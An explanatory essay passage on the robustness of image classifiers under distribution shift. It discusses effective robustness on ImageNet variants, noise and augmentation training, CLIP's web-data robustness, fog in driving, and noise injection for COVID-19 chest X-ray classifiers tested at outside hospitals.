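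A method can raise a network's effective robustness while making it less accurate on shifted pictures. Suppose it lowers the network's ordinary accuracy from 76% to 60% and its accuracy under the shift from 64% to 50%. If the baseline for a 60% network is 46%, the network has 4 points of effective robustness, but it now misclassifies 14 more shifted pictures in every hundred. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, $\tau=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, where $f'$ is the network with the method and $f$ is the same network without it. A useful method must have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

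### What 204 networks showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ready-made ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They counted 78 standard networks, 86 with some feature meant to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. These add up to 194, so one of the counts must be wrong. Most of the test conditions were synthetic, but seven were natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (household objects photographed against random backgrounds and from odd angles), frames from two collections of videos, and a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

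Across the non-standard networks, robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness to ImageNetV2. The table shows results for the most relevant ResNet-50s, in percent and percentage points. The $\sigma$ values belong to the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained for randomized smoothing.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
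|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| Smoothing, no noise | 75.7 | 41.8 | 0.3 |
| Smoothing, $\sigma=0.25$ | 70.3 | 40.7 | 0.3 |
| Smoothing, $\sigma=0.5$ | 64.2 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Smoothing, $\sigma=1$ | 53.1 | 34.9 | 0.1 |

Training with Gaussian noise raised effective robustness by about 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error for a test set of 10,000 images. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.2 points. Each point lost on ordinary photographs corresponds to a loss of about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, so the noise-trained network probably scored about 3 points lower there than the ordinary network. DeepAugment creates training images by passing photographs through deliberately damaged image-processing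 networks. Combined with AugMix, it gained 16 points on the corruptions but almost nothing on ImageNetV2.

The noise-trained networks in this collection, however, were not the best of their kind. The better-tuned recipe of Rusak and colleagues, which lost only 0.2 points on ordinary photographs, is not among the 204. It would presumably have avoided most of the loss. It is hard to guess whether it would also have risen above the baseline, but the DeepAugment result isn't encouraging, because that network did even better on corruptions.

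Noise did help on one natural shift. On single frames from YouTube videos, the ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise was 4.0 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one, with an effective robustness of 3.6 points. On a test set of 2,530 frames, that is about 100 extra correct answers, too many to attribute to chance in the choice of frames. Training on JPEG compression helped more, with a gain of 6.3 points. Video frames tend to be compressed and a little blurred, so these networks may have trained on similar images. Taori and colleagues leave the cause open, and the baseline is less reliable here because the video categories match ImageNet's poorly. The gain also did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts.

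They also calculated how synthetic corruptions correlate with natural shifts. The table gives the correlations of effective robustness across the non-standard networks, using the released, JPEG-compressed versions of the individual corruptions. The last two columns use a second collection of videos, ImageNet-Vid. A network passes the "neighbouring frames" test only if it correctly classifies a frame and all the similar frames just before and after it.

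| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single frames | Neighbouring frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Simulated fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| All corruptions, average | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Resistance to noise doesn't predict how well a network handles a new set of photographs or a new viewpoint. It does correlate with consistent answers from one video frame to the next, which makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small changes and noise training makes a network less sensitive to those. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Networks trained against adversarial perturbations are also unusually smooth, and they had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the neighbouring frames of ImageNet-Vid. Yet the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate than an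 ordinary ResNet-50 on the same test.

The correlations in the table are not necessarily causal. Brightness has the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, but a network trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3 on that dataset, practically the same as the ordinary network.

Only more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and the best of those trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached about 1.5. The most accurate network, trained on a Google collection of 300 million images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 predicted from the baseline. But another network trained on the same images had no effective robustness. The number of pictures alone doesn't seem to determine effective robustness.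 When Taori and colleagues randomly cut ImageNet to as little as a thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change.

### When synthetic tests do predict real ones

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the split between synthetic and natural shifts. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. DeepAugment combined with AugMix gained nothing on ImageNetV2 but cut the error on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Some gains on synthetic corruptions therefore carry over to unaltered images.

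Noise alone helped much less. Hendrycks and colleagues tested speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel value by $1+x$, where $x$ comes from a bell curve. The table gives a ResNet-50's error rates in percent, including those on the StreetView shop fronts described at the start.

| Test | Ordinary training | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 62.1 |
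| Shop fronts, same source | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| Shop fronts, older camera | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| Shop fronts, 2017 | 27.7 | 29.2 |
| Shop fronts, France | 56.7 | 57.4 |

The 1.8-point gain on ImageNet-R came without any gain on ordinary photographs, so it is a small but real gain in robustness. On the shop fronts, training with speckle noise made the network worse everywhere. The gap between North America and France shrank from 29.5 points to 28.9, but only because performance fell more in North America than in France, so the smaller gap is not an improvement.

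A fourth task was to recognise clothes in photographs that differed in zoom, viewpoint and how much of the garment was visible. Training with speckle noise raised the average score under these shifts from 55.1 to 55.8 out of 100, but it raised the score on pictures like the training set by more, from 77.6 to 78.9.

Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to their own collection and largely confirmed the result. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Among networks with some robustness method, excluding adversarially trained ones, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to renditions was 0.76. The two teams' findings are therefore closer than their conclusions. Renditions and blur mostly change texture and fine detail, as do many of ImageNet-C's corruptions. French shop fronts have different architecture,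 which grain and blur do not imitate.

The main result on noise from 2026, the on-off schedule of Wiemann and colleagues, looks less impressive by this standard. Training with impulse noise raised their ResNet50's accuracy by 1.4 points on ImageNet-R, but also by 0.7 points on ordinary photographs. A ResNet-152 is about 2.2 points more accurate than a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet and 5.2 points more accurate on ImageNet-R, so each point gained on the former comes with about 2.4 on the latter. At that rough rate, the 0.7-point gain alone predicts a gain of 1.7 points on ImageNet-R, slightly more than the noise produced. The vision transformer did a little better than predicted, gaining 2.1 points on ImageNet-R instead of 1.4. Two networks make a very crude baseline, but they suggest that the noise made the ResNet50 slightly better overall without making it especially robust.

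Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether a better choice of corruptions would predict robustness to natural shifts more reliably. They tested 40 corruptions to find which ones overlap, meaning that training on one also protects against the other. They then grouped the corruptions by their patterns of overlap into six categories. Five are roughly spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is mixed. When they checked the categories on 21 networks, the average correlation in robustness was 0.67 between corruptions in the same category and 0.10 between corruptions in different ones.

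Gaussian noise is a fine-grained artefact. If a change of hospital or season also alters lighting, colour and viewpoint, resistance to noise covers one of about six parts of the shift and predicts little about how well a model handles the rest.

Laugros and colleagues measured how well a set of corruptions predicts natural shifts by correlating the 21 networks' accuracy losses on it with their losses on five natural test sets. The average correlation was 0.67 for sets of six corruptions from two categories, 0.72 for sets with one corruption from each of the six categories, and 0.75 for sets with three from each. ImageNet-C and a related older benchmark averaged 0.70 and 0.65. The new sets had their largest advantage on ImageNet-R, where they averaged 0.71, compared with 0.57 and 0.44 for the older benchmarks. On ImageNetV2, the older benchmarks predicted better (0.86 and 0.92, against 0.79),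 which Laugros and colleagues could not explain.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, without correcting for how accurate each network was to begin with. They describe the networks' ordinary accuracies as comparable, but the 21 networks range from a ResNet-18 to a very large network trained on Instagram pictures, and these two types differ by 14 points of accuracy in Taori's list. Accurate networks tend to lose less under every kind of shift, so some of the agreement probably reflects accuracy rather than robustness. The finding that variety matters is more reliable, since all the figures come from the same 21 networks.

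### Training on pictures from the web

The models with by far the most effective robustness learned from images and captions from the web. The best known, OpenAI's CLIP, learned to match 400 million images to their captions. Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. No change to the training procedure had produced a similar improvement.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP is robust to distribution shift. To separate the effect of language from CLIP's other differences from an ordinary classifier, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with the usual class labels.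 The two networks had the same effective robustness, which was far below CLIP's.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. Starting from 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, they trained a network on the images alone, then taught it the ImageNet classes using labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, and a CLIP model trained on the same pictures scored 37.9%. Their average accuracies under the shifts were 18.8% and 19.9%. Both were more robust than ImageNet networks of similar accuracy. Language had made it easy to collect varied pictures, and that variety made the networks more robust.

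*Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared CLIP models trained on different web collections and found that changing where the pictures come from can raise effective robustness. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) cites two projects in which models with enough training data became about as robust as people.

Varied training images can help in two ways. A network may learn features from them that still work in new conditions, or the images may already include those conditions, as web collections do for many of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these two effects for drawings, paintings and other renditions. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and used it to sort a collection of 200 million images. At least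 7.9% of the collection, or 16 million images, were clearly renditions. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images of different kinds. The table gives percent accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

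On most tests of renditions, such as drawings, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate as models trained on the same number of random web images. This held for training sets of both 4 million and 57 million images. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings therefore came from having drawings in its training data.

On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the set of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, however, the photographs-only model had as much effective robustness as one trained on the whole web collection. Variety among ordinary photographs therefore helps with shifts between photographs. It is still unclear whether it helps by teaching better features or by including pictures taken from odd angles against odd backgrounds, because nobody sorted the photographs by angle and background as Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted them by style. In an earlier experiment,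 the model still did well after near-copies of the test images were removed from the training set, so it wasn't just recalling the test images.

Adding renditions to the training data improved performance on renditions by 23 points, while adding speckle noise improved it by 1.8 points on a similar test. The comparison is loose because the models and test sets differ, but the first gain is more than ten times the second, so those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

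### Weather on the road

None of these tests used pictures from a car, so they bear on driving only indirectly. Taori and colleagues came closest to a weather experiment when they tested a ResNet-50 trained on simulated fog. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 71.8%, and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.8 points. Training on simulated weather did not carry over well even to other kinds of simulated damage. Average accuracy on corruptions fell from 42.1% to 37.9% with fog training and barely changed with frost training, at 42.4%. Frost training also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.4 points.

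The ImageNetV2 result leaves open whether simulated fog helps with real fog, because ImageNetV2 is not a foggy test set. The Flickr pictures suggest that a simulation can be a good guide when it closely resembles the real thing, as computed blur does. Fog is harder to imitate. A formula can make contrast fade with distance, but a real foggy road also brings drops on the lens, halos around headlights and reflections from the wet surface.

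A direct comparison would train one copy of a detector on clear scenes with added noise, a second on clear scenes with simulated fog, and a third on real foggy scenes, using the same number of images for each. The test would use real fog on roads that appear in none of the training sets, since the detector trained on real fog might otherwise do better because it had already seen the roads. The comparison would also need a clear-weather test to calculate effective robustness.

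Noise training would probably be the least effective remedy for real fog, since it made networks worse even in simulated fog. Results on renditions, such as drawings, give a rough idea of how much training on real footage might help. The model trained on random web images, of which between 8% and 14% were renditions and many others were hard to classify, did nearly as well on renditions as the model whose training set was 23% renditions. If weather affects models the way drawing style does, a modest share of real fog images in the training data would help a lot. That is a big assumption, but the possibility makes it reasonable for NHTSA to ask Tesla how many images of fog, glare and dust its training data contains.

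### COVID-19 X-rays from other hospitals

Carmakers can collect more data by sending out more cars in bad weather, but hospitals often can't collect more scans, because privacy law restricts sharing them and some diseases are rare. Mai and Hall (2025) tested training with noise for this situation in *Noise Injection: Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Limited Size Datasets*.

Mai and Hall trained a neural network to tell COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia on chest X-rays. The training set held 509 images, 245 of COVID-19 and 264 of other pneumonia, from one medical network in the Valencia region of Spain. They tested the neural network on 97 more images from the same medical network and on 849 images from other sources. In the second test set, the COVID-19 images came from Arkansas and Germany, and the other pneumonia images came from two large American collections. They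 cropped every image to the chest, which should have removed many of the markings near the edges that had misled earlier neural networks.

In each pass through the training set, they randomly applied small amounts of Gaussian, speckle, salt-and-pepper or Poisson (shot) noise. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the salt-and-pepper noise affected 5% of the pixels. They trained the network 31 times with noise and 31 times without, from different random starting points, and averaged the results.

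The table gives the AUC, the ranking score used in the earlier X-ray studies, together with the share of each group that the network labelled correctly.

| Measure | Home, no noise | Home, noise | Outside, no noise | Outside, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.879 |
| Other pneumonia recognised | 77.0% | 80.3% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| COVID-19 recognised | 77.8% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
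| Accuracy | 77.3% | 77.2% | 71.4% | 79.2% |

Training with noise raised the AUC on outside images by 0.052, the result that matters most to a hospital considering the network, and raised accuracy on them by nearly 8 points. Other pneumonias make up 73% of these images, so always answering "other pneumonia" would be right 73% of the time. The network did slightly worse than that when trained without noise and 6 points better when trained with it.

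Mai and Hall put more emphasis on the gap between home and outside data, but their figures overstate the benefit of noise. They report that the AUC gap shrank from 0.060 to 0.021, but these are absolute values. Without noise, the network did better on home data than on outside data, and with noise the order reversed. Counting the direction, the difference moved by 0.080, of which 0.052 came from improvement on outside data and 0.028 from worse performance on home data. About a third of the change was therefore a loss, of the same kind that narrowed the gap between North American and French shop fronts.

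The opposite happened with specificity. Because of the way Mai and Hall numbered the classes, specificity is the share of COVID-19 images that the network recognised. Its gap widened from 0.046 to 0.112 because recognition fell by 5 points on images from the training sources, while it improved slightly on images from outside sources. Their abstract lists specificity among the measures whose gap improved, but their table contradicts this. The gap is a poor measure in both cases, and the scores on outside images are a better one.

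The 31 repetitions account for random variation in training, but not in the choice of test images, because every run used the same ones. With 38 COVID-19 images and 59 others, the choice of images alone gives the home AUC a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so the fall at home might look different on another 97 patients. The outside test is nearly nine times as large, and its result is more trustworthy. Noise also raised the standard deviation of the home AUC between runs from 0.010 to 0.042, so a hospital that trained a single network could easily get one rather worse than the average suggests.

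Noise worked in an unusual way here because Mai and Hall trained only a small classifier, with about 174,000 weights, on top of a frozen ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet photographs. The noise could therefore change only how much the classifier relied on each of the ResNet-50's features, not what those features detected in an X-ray. Pixel noise makes some features fluctuate more than others, and the classifier does better if it relies more on the steadier ones, much as noise shifted weight from the faint tint to the lung shadow in the two-cue example. Features that respond to fine texture probably fluctuate most, and scanners and compression software also differ in the fine texture they produce. That would explain the gain, though Mai and Hall did not check which features lost weight.

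It also means that the experiment provides little evidence about training a whole network with noise, as most of the earlier work did. The experiment didn't compare noise with any other method, and a penalty on large weights or AugMix might have done as well on 509 images. The results also don't show which of the four kinds of noise helped.

Mai and Hall then repeated the experiment with COVID-19 and other pneumonia images from unrelated hospitals. The outside tests used whichever sources were left over, so the rows are not strictly comparable. "US" is the NIH collection.

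| COVID-19 / other pneumonia | Home AUC, no noise | Home AUC, noise | Outside AUC, no noise | Outside AUC, noise | COVID-19 recognised outside, no noise | COVID-19 recognised outside, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain / Spain | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.827 | 0.879 | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Germany / US | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.747 | 0.774 | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Germany / Spain | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.721 | 0.768 | 26.8% | 18.8% |
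| Spain / US | 0.895 | 0.790 | 0.661 | 0.713 | 45.5% | 45.2% |

Training with noise raised the outside AUC every time, by 0.027 to 0.052, a more consistent effect than any it had on ImageNet. It also lowered the home AUC every time, by as much as 0.105 for the last pair. But the choice of hospitals seems to have mattered more than the noise. Without noise, the outside AUC was 0.08 to 0.17 lower when the data for the two diseases came from unrelated hospitals, and adding noise recovered only part of that loss.

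An AUC of 0.999 on test data from the same sources as the training data is suspicious, because COVID-19 is hard to tell from other pneumonias on an X-ray. The network could get every answer right just by telling German scanners from Spanish ones, which may not be hard. Mai and Hall suggest that taking the images of both diseases from a single medical network removes some of these shortcuts, but the Spanish data of DeGrave and colleagues showed that shortcuts can remain even when the images come from the same region.

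A doctor would care most about the last two columns. Trained on German COVID-19 images and American pneumonia images, the network missed about 88% of the COVID-19 cases at other hospitals, with or without noise in training. Its AUC of 0.774 looks tolerable because AUC measures only how well the network ranks COVID-19 images above the others. To make a diagnosis, the network also needs a cut-off, and at the new hospitals nearly every image fell on the same side of it. Each new hospital could reset the cut-off with a few hundred labelled X-rays, but it could also train the network on them.
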